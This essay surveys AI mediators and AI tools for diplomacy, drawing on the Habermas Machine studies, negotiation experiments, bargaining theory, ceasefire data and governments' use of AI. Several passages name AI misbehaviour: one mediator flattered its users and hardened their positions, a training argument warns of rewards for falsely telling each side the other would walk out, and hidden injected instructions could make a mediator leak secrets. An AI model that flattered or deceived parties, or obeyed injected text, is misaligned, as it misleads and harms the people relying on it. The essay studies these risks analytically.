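At Camp David, President Carter's team heard each side's objections in private and wrote every draft itself. An AI mediator is software that would do the same job for all the parties, any of whom could refuse its proposed terms. It would learn what they want through conversation and control how much each side finds out about the other.

### One mediation, step by step

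Suppose two armies on opposite sides of a river are negotiating over reopening a bridge. An AI mediator first interviews each delegation in private. Both want ambulances to cross, but the eastern side will never let enemy soldiers search them, and the western side suspects that some will carry weapons.

Next, the software maps the dispute. It records that the sides agree on the ambulance traffic and disagree on the searches. It also records their factual disagreement over whether an ambulance carried rifles in March, because evidence might settle that question and bargaining will not.

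The software then writes a draft in which soldiers from both sides search each ambulance in daylight. Both delegations send objections privately. The eastern side rejects the use of soldiers, and the western side wants a list of registered vehicles. In the revised draft, monitors from a neutral country search registered ambulances. The software repeats this cycle until both sides accept a text or it has no new revisions to offer.

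Privacy helps because the eastern side can tell the mediator in its interview that it could accept neutral monitors. If it offered them directly to the western side, that side might take the offer as weakness and ask for more. When the monitors appear in the mediator's draft, the western side cannot tell whose idea they were.

### The Habermas Machine

Most recent work on AI mediators starts from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used it with small groups in Britain, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

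Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model then writes candidate statements for the group. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The program counts the predictions like ballots in a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write objections to the winner, and the program repeats the process with the objections included. One question takes about 15 minutes.

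To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. Mediators earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after objections. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

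Participants' views also moved closer together. Agreement scores rose by about eight points on average, where a group that splits 80% to 20% on a proposal scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But when a human mediator's statement won, groups converged about as much as they did with the machine. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest that the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

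The first statements gave minority opinions 29% of the weight, almost exactly their share, and the revised ones gave them 36%. This is reassuring for citizens who fear being outvoted. In a three-week online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions, but not at all on Brexit, where people had already taken sides.

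Participants gave up nothing by endorsing one of these statements, whereas a government that signs a ceasefire makes concessions. The election also suits a group of citizens better than two governments. If each government prefers a different draft, the vote is tied, and either one can refuse the result anyway. A mediator between states would first have to discard every draft that either side considers worse than no agreement.

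### Larger groups and new objections

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider how to use the method with many more people. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters, and people could inspect the statements at every level. Treaty conferences already do something similar through regional groups. Nobody has shown that the method works at that size, and the researchers worry that statements written to win a large crowd's endorsement would be short and bland.

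They also acknowledge that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy, which may be the main purpose of talks after a conflict.

Another problem is that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This saves participants' attention, but the mediator then receives only the representative's version of their views.

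Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied to the 2024 study with a letter in *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. They argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. A government could make the same mistake by treating a computer's draft as neutral even though somebody chose the rule that selected it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. That objection is weaker in diplomacy, where the parties usually meet to agree on a text.

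### Quarrels with something at stake

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied an angry dispute between a buyer and a seller. The buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, thinks the wrong one arrived, and wants a refund. The seller blames the buyer for misreading the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The sellers were 164 people from an online panel, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among goals such as avoiding a refund and removing the buyer's review, and could earn a bonus by achieving the goals they had given the most points.

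Some disputes had an AI mediator, with a small model deciding when to step in and GPT-5 writing the messages. Others had a human mediator from the same panel, or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' points.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). If AI mediation really did lower the rate from 54% to 47%, researchers would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

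Hale and Gratch also added up both sides' points. When the sides' priorities differed more, leaving more room for trades, AI mediators tended to achieve higher totals than human ones. This result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's points alone (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that an AI mediator creates more value than no mediator. Walking away counted as zero points, so a higher total could reflect more deals, better deals or both.

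The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, the AI offered two options: a brief apology in return for a corrected review and 20% store credit, or a return of the jersey for a full refund. In a typical human message, the mediator told both sides that they would have to compromise. The negativity of sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI stepped in, with no significant change in the other groups. A language model scored the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's.

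The AI mediator could suggest good trades partly because it already had both sides' points. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested whether software could work out each side's priorities from a private conversation before the parties meet. Human mediators often skip this step. In a survey the paper cites, 34% did so in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. The AI estimated the students' priorities and attitudes more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the professionals. Students in both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome after the conversation.

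But the software was too agreeable. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, nearly twice the professionals' rate. Students who used it rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a professional rated them less important (down 0.36). An AI mediator that flattered two delegations before a summit could therefore harden both sides' positions. Bergen and Kraus then instructed the software to challenge vague answers, and the share of affirming messages fell to 17% in a study of 22 new students. The gain in trust was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because people like being agreed with. No student went on to negotiate, so neither study shows whether the preparation leads to better deals.

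*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested mediators without human parties. Language models played every role in six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, including a contract dispute between a drug company and a health insurer. When the parties were competitive, a mediator designed around research on social skills raised the consensus score by 10.65%, compared with 7.01% for a generic mediator. Another language model scored consensus from what the parties wrote, partly from whether their tone was cooperative. In 91% of cases, people who compared pairs of excerpts agreed with that model about which showed more consensus. But the score would also rise if a party politely gave away far too much.

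### From a jersey to a ceasefire

The jersey dispute resembles a war in some ways. Both sides feel wronged, anger makes them walk away from deals they might have liked, and each holds something that hurts the other. Removing both reviews is like a mutual withdrawal of troops, but a website can delete them in the same second. Two armies can't withdraw that way, so whichever side moves first is exposed. None of the three experiments includes this commitment problem.

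The seller also speaks for one person and loses at most a three-dollar bonus by walking away. A ceasefire delegate speaks for a government and perhaps for absent commanders, some of whom may do better if the war continues. The seller has good reason to report points honestly, because the points determine the bonus, but a government would expect its enemy to exploit whatever it revealed.

Another problem is that studies have compared the Habermas Machine and the GPT-5 mediator with amateurs, but never with an experienced UN envoy. The evidence is better for using the software to assist such an envoy, by drafting possible trades or helping a delegation sort out its priorities before the talks.

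### Consulting a thousand Libyans

In 2020, during talks between Libya's rival authorities, the United Nations used Remesh, an online platform for large group conversations, to consult Libyans who were not part of the talks. Participants type answers to a question and vote on some of the other answers. The software uses the votes to estimate how much support each answer has in the whole group, and it sorts participants into clusters with similar views. The estimates make the exercise possible because, if 1,000 people each wrote one answer, having everyone vote on every answer would take about a million votes.

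About 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 joined a two-hour dialogue on 16 October, according to UNSMIL, the UN's mission in Libya. The mission wanted their views before its talks with young people opened two days later. It held another dialogue the following January. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that more than 70% of the participants viewed the latest results of the talks positively.

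The mission wrote that summary of its own process, as Libya Herald's *Libyans fear obstructive status quo* (2021) pointed out. The newspaper found it notable that the summary contained no criticism of the UN, which Libyans often attack fiercely on social media. Participants needed an internet connection and two free hours, so they may not have been typical Libyans.

Officers from the armed camps signed a ceasefire on 23 October after meeting in Geneva, but Remesh did not mediate between the camps. A consultation like this can show a human mediator which terms the public might accept and give a wary leader evidence that a concession would be popular, though the armed groups could still ignore the results.

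### What no mediator can get the parties to tell it

Even a perfect AI mediator would miss some deals that would benefit both sides. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a simple sale. Suppose one government holds a port that another wants to buy. Each government knows what the port is worth to itself, but knows only that its value to the other is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. They report their values to a mediator, who decides whether the sale goes ahead and at what price.

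Ideally the sale would happen whenever the port is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme can achieve this if both sides take part voluntarily and look after their own interests, and nobody outside adds money.

The reason is that honesty costs each side money. Suppose each side gives the mediator a sealed price, and the mediator sets the final price halfway between them if the buyer's is higher. A buyer who reports a lower number pays less if the deal goes through. In the standard solution of this game, a buyer who values the port at 0.60 offers about 0.48, and a seller who values it at 0.40 asks for about 0.52. The port is worth 0.20 more to the buyer, but the mediator announces that no deal is possible because the offer is below the asking price.

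In this game the sale goes through only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. No other scheme does better on average with these values. It completes only 9 of every 16 worthwhile deals, but the ones it misses are the least valuable. Its average surplus is 9/64, compared with 1/6 under perfect honesty, so it realises 27/32 of the possible total, or about 84%.

If a mediator charged the buyer the seller's reported value and paid the seller the buyer's reported value, neither side could improve its own price by lying. But the mediator would have to pay the difference between the two values on every sale, which is the entire surplus from the trade. Outside powers sometimes put money into a settlement, as the United States did with aid to Egypt and Israel after their 1979 treaty, though not on this formula.

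The theorem applies only when the parties cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If everyone knew that the port was worth less than 0.5 to the seller and more than 0.5 to the buyer, a price of 0.5 would always work. The limit would also disappear if the mediator could check the values, but there is often no record of what a government would really pay or endure.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought's researchers acknowledge that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator in their design for automated negotiation. They hope to make such occasions rare, hard to recognise or barely beneficial. When a reader asked for details, they suggested, without proofs, that real negotiators are not the perfect calculators the theorem assumes, that parties who deal with each other repeatedly have reputations to protect, and that bringing in more issues and more parties might help.

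People may well fail to work out the best lie to tell a mediator, but a good AI delegate, which Forethought also wants each party to have, would be better at finding it. A mediator that gets honest answers only because the parties can't work out how best to lie would therefore become less reliable as their delegates improved.

Reputation works if somebody eventually discovers the lie. A trading partner may discover it, but a government that overstated its willingness to fight may never be tested. The reader also pointed out that a series of negotiations is one larger game, so the theorem still applies, although the total loss might be smaller.

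The hope that more issues would help has some mathematical support. In 2007 Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that the loss shrinks towards zero as the parties settle more independent decisions of the same kind together. Suppose a buyer reports its values for 100 ports on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mediator requires a quarter of them to be below 0.25, a quarter between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. The buyer can no longer claim that every port is nearly worthless, and it does best by putting the right ports in each group. The 100-point budgets in the previous section restrain exaggeration in a similar way. But a peace settlement has perhaps ten issues, they affect one another, and nobody knows how a government's values are distributed.

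### What a mediator adds in a crisis

Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator with no army or money can still make a difference by passing on information, but only if the side receiving it has reason to believe it.

In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, A could demand 0.65, which B would certainly accept, or risk demanding 0.75, which B would accept only if war would cost it a lot. Suppose a mediator knows B's cost of war and wants peace above everything else. It will tell A that B is ready to fight, even if that is false, because A will then make the safe demand. A knows this, so it ignores the message. A would believe a mediator who wants A to do well, because that mediator would say B is ready to fight only when it was true and would otherwise encourage A to press for 0.75.

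In June 1999, Russia's envoy and Finland's president together presented Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević with terms for ending NATO's bombing, and he accepted. Russia had opposed the bombing, so its message that he would get no better offer was hard to dismiss as NATO propaganda. Historians also give other reasons for his decision.

The Habermas Machine's developers trained it to maximise endorsement. A mediator trained the same way to produce peace agreements would resemble the mediator that A ignores, because training would reward it for telling each side that the other was about to walk out, whether or not that was true.

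Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani reached a more hopeful result in *Mediation and Peace* (2015). In their model, a mediator that cannot enforce a settlement does as well as an arbitrator who can. Each side tells the mediator in confidence how strong it is, and the mediator then recommends a settlement according to a rule it fixed in advance. This works because the mediator does not always let a strong side know that its opponent is weak. For example, it sometimes recommends an even split between a strong side and a weak one, so a strong side that is offered an even split cannot be sure it would gain by fighting, and it accepts. Two governments talking directly cannot achieve this, because each hears whatever the other admits.

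Some wars still happen in the model. It also takes each side's strength as given, although the prospect of mediation could affect how much governments arm. A program might follow a fixed rule more reliably than an envoy under pressure from a foreign ministry. But both sides would need to confirm that it does, and nobody can yet confirm this for a large language model by inspecting its code.

The scheme depends on secrecy. The mediator could run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps the machine's operator from reading the data and can prove to outsiders which program is running. It could also delete the interviews once the talks end. Even with both measures, its proposals could leak information, because a delegation could submit fifty slightly different demands and work out from the replies what the other side has admitted. The mediator would have to limit the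 number of attempts and make its answers less informative, as Hörner and colleagues' mediator does. The hidden instructions that can mislead a search tool could also make a mediator reveal confidential information.

### Bias, and mediators that fail together

Kydd found a mediator's bias useful when everyone knows about it, but a bias that neither side can see has no such benefit. In the Habermas Machine, hidden bias could come from the model that predicts people's rankings. Tessler and colleagues warn that such a model may misread people who do not write standard English or whose views were rare in its training data. Those people's ballots would then count equally in the election but misrepresent their opinions. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. A government might refuse to make corrections, since each would reveal more of its real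 priorities to the mediator.

Hale and Gratch note that the Western slant of language models could also produce worse outcomes in disputes between cultures. Testers can look for one kind of slant by running the same dispute twice with the countries' names swapped and checking whether the proposed terms swap too. This test would miss a model that favoured, for example, written guarantees over personal ones, whichever side asked for them.

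Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the UN each mediate with their own staff, habits and blind spots, and a mistake by one envoy usually damages one set of talks. AI mediators from different companies might all run on the same model. If that model handled disputes over holy sites badly, so would every mediator built on it, and a government that asked another of them for a second opinion would get the same mistake.

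Suppose mediators are working on twenty disputes, and each mediation has a 5% chance of failing badly. On average, one will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of four or more is under 2%. If all twenty mediators share one model and one hidden flaw, there is a 5% chance that they all fail. A hostile government that learned how to manipulate the model in one negotiation could try the same method in the others. The developer could fix the flaw everywhere with a single update, or introduce a new one while all twenty negotiations are under way.

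## Tools for writing agreements that hold

An AI mediator may find a text that both delegations like, but both sides still have to comply with it. In the earlier example of the rising state, both sides preferred a permanent split to war, but B attacked anyway because A would soon be strong enough to demand more. Agreements also break down when one side finds a reading of the text that lets it take more, denies having broken a rule, or decides that breaking a rule is worth the penalty.

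Before signing, negotiators could search the draft for loopholes with software, name an AI arbitrator for later disputes, and set up devices that respond automatically to a breach. Arbitration and automatic responses also require monitoring to detect breaches.

### Testing a clause before anyone signs it

Forethought's charter tech would turn a set of rules into a diagram of who holds each role, what they may do, what a decision requires, and what a wronged party can do about it. It would flag anything unclear for the drafters to clarify, then compare the diagram with a library of known failures, such as a chair who controls the agenda. It might also run simulations in which AI agents, some of them malicious, act under the rules. Finally, it would propose safer wording that keeps the drafters' intent.

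Suppose a draft ceasefire tells both armies to stop hostile acts and lets each respond to the other's violations. A diagram of these terms would show that each army may respond, but not what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has happened, or how large the response can be. By default, the army that wants to respond decides these questions.

An AI agent playing a commander who wants to restart the war could send a patrol to the ceasefire line, call the other side's warning shot a violation, and shell a village. The other side would regard the shelling as a violation and respond. Both armies could return to full-scale war while claiming to observe the ceasefire.

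On 2 December 2024, days after its ceasefire with Israel began, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah launched two projectiles towards territory under Israeli control, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Suspension of Hostilities in the Israel-Hezbollah Armed Conflict*. Hezbollah called the launch a warning after "repeated violations" by Israel. Israel's prime minister called it "a serious violation", and Israel struck more than 20 targets in Lebanon.

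Lawyers already have guidance on drafting clear agreements. The Public International Law & Policy Group (PILPG), which advises negotiators, compared more than 200 ceasefires for *The Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook* (2013). The handbook recommends stating each side's rights and obligations clearly, and PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide* adds that definitions help the parties understand the terms the same way.

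But a list of prohibited acts can create a new loophole. The handbook notes that hostile acts can include propaganda. If the draft above adopted that definition, it would permit artillery fire in response to a radio broadcast. Each clause looks harmless alone, so drafters need to check them in pairs. Software can easily check all 1,770 pairs in a 60-clause agreement, which would be tedious for lawyers.

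A safer version might define violations as firing across the line, moving heavy weapons near it, or flying armed drones over it. A joint commission would rule on each complaint within 48 hours, and until then an army could use force only to stop an attack in progress. The software would then search the new version for loopholes. An army that feared a ruling could keep its commissioners at home, so the commission needs a neutral chair who can decide without them. The list also omits cyberattacks. Letting the chair rule on unlisted acts would close that gap but bring back some of the vagueness.

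Negotiators sometimes make terms vague on purpose. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, warn that Russia could easily undermine a ceasefire in Ukraine by insisting on intentionally ambiguous conditions. In other cases, the stronger side openly reserves the right to decide what counts as a violation. In 2026, WSB-TV's *In Mideast and around the world, everyone's talking 'ceasefire.'* reported that Israeli leaders were stressing their freedom to act against what they considered violations. The scholar H.A. Hellyer complained that people treated Israeli strikes as compatible with the truce but treated similar acts by others as its collapse. Software could flag a clause that reserves this freedom, but the weaker side may already understand the clause and sign because its alternatives are worse.

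Forethought suggests developing charter tech with online organisations and open-source projects that often change their rules, because researchers can compare the software's warnings with what members then do. Treaties change too rarely to allow many such comparisons. Forethought warns that people can use the software to exploit weaknesses as well as fix them. If only one delegation tested a treaty, it could find a loophole in its own favour and keep quiet about it, as Italy could have done with the two versions of Article 17. Delegations could avoid this by testing each draft together.

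### AI arbitration

Parties can dispute the facts even when the rules are clear. On 16 November 2016, shortly before Colombia's government and the FARC rebels signed their revised peace agreement, two FARC fighters were killed. According to *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021), the rebels' chief negotiator said the two had been on their way to a demobilisation zone, while the army said they were 69 km from any such zone and were involved in crime.

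In Forethought's design for AI arbitration, the software reads an agreement before any dispute arises, and the parties confirm that it has interpreted the terms correctly. If they disagree, it gathers records, interviews each side and considers the case from the standpoint of legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party. It simulates a debate between these views and issues a ruling with reasons. Either party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or more for human reviewers, and can ultimately go to court. The system could also move money that a third party holds in escrow until the dispute is settled, and it would add a small penalty for evidence that was very probably fraudulent.

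In the Colombian case, the software could have checked the 69 km on a map in seconds. But men 69 km from a zone can still be travelling towards it, and the evidence of what they were doing came from two sides that had been at war for decades. Forethought acknowledges that current systems aren't equipped to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events. Armies also control their own cameras and logs, so they could forge the evidence. Forethought adds that AI judgement may not yet be good enough when the stakes are high, and that nobody can currently build a system as verifiably neutral as the full design requires.

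Enforcement is a separate problem. Forethought expects the legal system or a self-enforcing contract to back up the arbitrator's rulings, but no court can make an army leave a town. When Ethiopia and Eritrea made peace in December 2000, they agreed that a boundary commission's ruling would be final and binding. In 2002 the commission placed Badme, the town where the war had begun, in Eritrea. Ethiopia kept control of it and did not agree to implement the ruling fully until 2018. A faster or more neutral arbitrator would not have made Ethiopia comply sooner.

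Most ceasefires have an even weaker legal basis. PILPG explains that the great majority since the Second World War have involved a non-state armed group, so they do not count as treaties. A third state can act as guarantor, and a signed text makes violations harder to justify, but forcing an unwilling party to comply is still very difficult.

AI arbitration looks more useful for small incidents when leaders on both sides want the ceasefire to survive. Sticher argues that even committed leaders find ceasefires hard to keep, because opponents of peace can sabotage them and each side may misread violations. A quick finding that a shot came from a nervous sentry could prevent retaliation. Forethought proposes running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one, with only the human's rulings binding. A ceasefire commission could start by testing the software on its own closed cases.

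### Automatic responses

Arbitration matters more if a ruling has consequences. A *commitment device* makes a promised response happen without a new political decision. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one, which diplomats called snapback. If a state in the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep the old ones lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China rejected the move.

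Snapback also had weaknesses that rule-testing software might have found. It did not penalise the United States for leaving the deal in 2018. Two years later, the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, arguing that the Council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members rejected the claim.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some parts of a treaty. Such a system could break a deal into small steps, so that neither side has to trust the other with the whole deal at once. For example, if two armies are afraid to withdraw first, each side could place money in escrow and withdraw in ten stages, with the software releasing a tenth of the money after each verified stage.

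Automatic responses are dangerous when the software makes a mistake, particularly if the response is a missile strike, which can't be reversed the way a payment can. If the software wrongly reports a breach on one day in a thousand, there is a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Forethought also warns that commitment devices could start a race to extort others by making threats credible. Suppose countries A and B share a pipeline, and A threatens to blow it up unless B pays 20. The explosion would cost B 40 and A 10. B can refuse, because A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. But if A installs a device that destroys the pipeline automatically unless B pays, B is better off paying. B could protect itself by first installing a device that blocks any payment, so each side has a reason to act before the other. If both install their devices at the same time, the pipeline explodes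 and they lose 50 between them.

Forethought also worries that people will lock in choices before they are wise enough to make them. A device that kept enforcing the 1982 payment terms for seabed mining would have made it much harder for governments to drop them in 1994. Negotiators can reduce this risk with an expiry date or a way for all parties to switch the device off together, though a temporary device gives less protection.

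### How long past settlements lasted

*Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 relapsed. It cites an estimate that about 40% return to war within a decade. Researchers do not agree on what makes peace last. Caplan describes an earlier study by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, which found that the most durable settlements followed long wars in countries with a democratic past, gave threatened groups territorial autonomy, and had security guarantees from outsiders. Of these conditions, negotiators can influence only autonomy and security guarantees.

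PA-X, the University of Edinburgh's database of peace agreements, lets researchers compare the texts in more detail. It covers every stage of a peace process, from talks about talks to implementation, and initially ran from 1990 to 2016 (Bell and Badanjak, *Introducing PA-X*). In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher used PA-X to study written civil war ceasefires up to 2019. They matched the ceasefires with records of conflict deaths and sorted them into three types.

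| Type of ceasefire | What the text contains | Over within three months, if one death ends it | Risk of ending at any given time, compared with a cessation of hostilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation of hostilities | A halt to fighting, without the provisions below | Almost 70% | — |
| Preliminary | A way to check or secure compliance | 50% | 52% lower |
| Definitive | Demobilisation and terms on the issues in dispute | 30% | 71% lower |

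The last column comes from Clayton and Sticher's main model of 190 ceasefires, which allows more deaths before a ceasefire counts as over. A ceasefire also counts as over when a new one replaces it, which can be a sign of progress. The model has 147 endings, but only 73 if violence alone counts. On that narrower count, the risk is 50% lower for preliminary ceasefires and 57% lower for definitive ones, and the difference between the two is no longer statistically reliable. Sticher points out that the narrower count works against definitive ceasefires, because they almost always replace successful preliminary ones.

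PeaceRep's *PA-X Data featured in new analysis of ceasefire design and effectiveness* concludes that the analysis shows the importance of demobilisation and substantive terms. But enemies who agree to disarm may already expect peace, and might have kept an agreement without those terms. Park's *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* found that of 50 ceasefires signed between 1989 and 2008, five were signed as the fighting stopped and ten afterwards. Park warns that whatever leads parties to agree late in a peace process may also influence which provisions they include.

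Selection can also make a useful clause look harmful. In Clayton and Sticher's data, definitive ceasefires with monitoring provisions ended sooner than those without. Sticher suggests that parties may include monitoring in the hardest cases, which are more likely to fail anyway. Software that learned only which clauses accompany a long peace might therefore advise drafters to leave out monitoring. *Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024), a review for mediators, separates provisions that researchers have found to affect how long peace lasts from those for which they have found no effect, and urges caution in applying the results. The same caution applies to a library of known failures for rule-testing software.

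### When power is shifting

Promises are hardest to secure when the state making them is about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that powerful AI would soon let it threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are unsure whether AI can provide such an advantage, but think the fear alone could tempt a rival to attack first.

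A state's promise can be hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that seems large today may later be trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger, and a state's intentions may change as its leaders change or power tempts them. Spending money now to show goodwill proves little, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. Public promises are weak too, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if their own country benefits.

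In the example of the rising state, A could raise its yearly share from 0.6 to about 0.915 by breaking its promise. With later years discounted, that gain is worth about 3.15 years of the prize's entire output. To make its promise of a permanent split credible, A would have to put more than that in escrow, to be forfeited if it broke the promise.

Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow. A state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then and break its promise. The deposit may be too large for the state's politicians to accept or too small to restrain the state. A much stronger state might also take its deposit back by force. They suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the hosts could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

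A temporary promise may be enough. If A could bind itself to give B 60% of the prize for nine years, B would prefer peace even knowing that A would take almost everything afterward. B's total would be about 4.0, versus 3.85 from fighting now, and A would also do slightly better than in a war. The deposit would need to be worth about 2.9 years of output when A became strong, and the holder could return it gradually over the nine years. But B's government would have to defend a treaty that leaves its successors with very little.

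Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields* (weapons that can fire only in response to aggression) and automatic systems that would destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first. An active shield needs a definition of aggression that a machine can apply, so it raises the problem of the undefined "violation" in a more dangerous form. Rivals would also have to believe that the United States had no other weapons capable of a first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

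When a rival is unsure how strong the United States will become or what it will want, several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy and closer congressional control over the use of force, might reassure the rival enough to keep it from attacking. But when a shift in power is large and certain, careful drafting cannot make the rising state's promise believable. Software that tests an agreement's rules could even make matters worse. If it correctly showed the rival that no clause would restrain the rising state, the rival would have a stronger reason to attack before the shift happened.

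## Who would adopt the tools

Nearly everything that governments have publicly described doing with AI needs no rival's consent. Diplomats search, summarise, translate and draft for their own delegation.

### Great powers

Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, described a diplomatic use of AI at a Moscow conference on 27 November 2026. According to the state news agency TASS, he said a user can give an AI system a possible diplomatic agreement, ask for its thoughts, and then ask how the text could "better reflect Russia's stance" and argue more strongly for Russia's concerns. He added that people must check the results every time. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* notes that he did not say whether he had used AI to prepare for negotiations.

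Dmitriev also claimed that Russian models could help prepare "geopolitical breakthroughs". He was speaking at an event organised by Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models, so he had reason to promote them. But any delegation with a chatbot can do what he described. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had resumed three-way talks in Abu Dhabi about two weeks earlier. The prompts he quoted improve a draft for one side, but the same model could also list changes that Kyiv would value and Moscow would hardly notice.

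The US State Department uses AI to translate documents and summarise information, according to the Bloomberg columnist Karishma Vaswani (2026). Individual diplomats also use AI to study their counterparts' biographies and test their own arguments, mostly teaching themselves, according to a December 2025 Belfer Center report by the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting in Spain and found them uncomfortably close to the State Department's own.

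Official deployments tend to cover more routine work. At the British Foreign Office, a language model drafts replies to emails about lost passports and marriage documents, and an officer approves or edits each draft.

Slunkin wants the State Department to build one secure platform that combines analysis, negotiation modelling and prediction. He suggests that the department work with technology companies on specialised negotiation models, starting with declassified archives and completed talks. He also recommends regular AI training for every officer and promotion based partly on successful use of the tools. He wants the United States to lead on rules for labelling AI-generated content.

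Eventually, two AI agents might play out a negotiation thousands of times. In Slunkin's made-up example, the system estimates that a certain mix of an old treaty, a joint oil project and a prisoner exchange raises the chance of a deal by 34%. No published test of a simulator supports such a precise estimate. The promotion rule would also give officers a reason to keep quiet when AI failed, because their careers would depend on using it successfully.

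A great power already has specialists on most countries, so it would gain most from connecting what they know, as Slunkin's platform would. Judging by his report, its main fear is that a rival will do this first.

### Small states

In May 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was visiting 12 countries and expected to meet hundreds of people. For the previous three months he had been using what Vaswani calls a diplomatic "second brain", which he assembled himself, mostly from free software. He explains how it works in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026).

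He types or speaks a question into WhatsApp, which sends it to an AI agent built on NanoClaw, an open-source program. The agent draws on a database of speeches and transcripts, many of them his own. The database records how people, causes and dates connect, and he can search it by meaning as well as by keyword. A language model then writes an answer, a brief or the first draft of a speech. The agent he uses most runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. He says he has not dared to switch it off, and when a new version of NanoClaw came out, he installed it on a second machine and left the old one running.

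Balakrishnan protects the system by putting only published material in it. He says a hacker would get his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. This is sensible, but it limits the tool's use in a negotiation. The tool can remind him what Singapore has said about a dispute, but it has no information about the worst deal Singapore would accept. The evidence that it helps also comes from only one enthusiastic user.

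Small delegations without a minister who can build his own software gain even more from cheap AI help with reading and drafting. The Bonn climate pilot tried to help such delegations. Negotiators from nine African countries used AI to generate questions, find overlooked perspectives and combine their contributions, and an AI interviewer questioned some of them about their positions. In feedback, 91% said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed. The World Economic Forum article also reports that empathy rose by 35% and coordination time fell by 60%.

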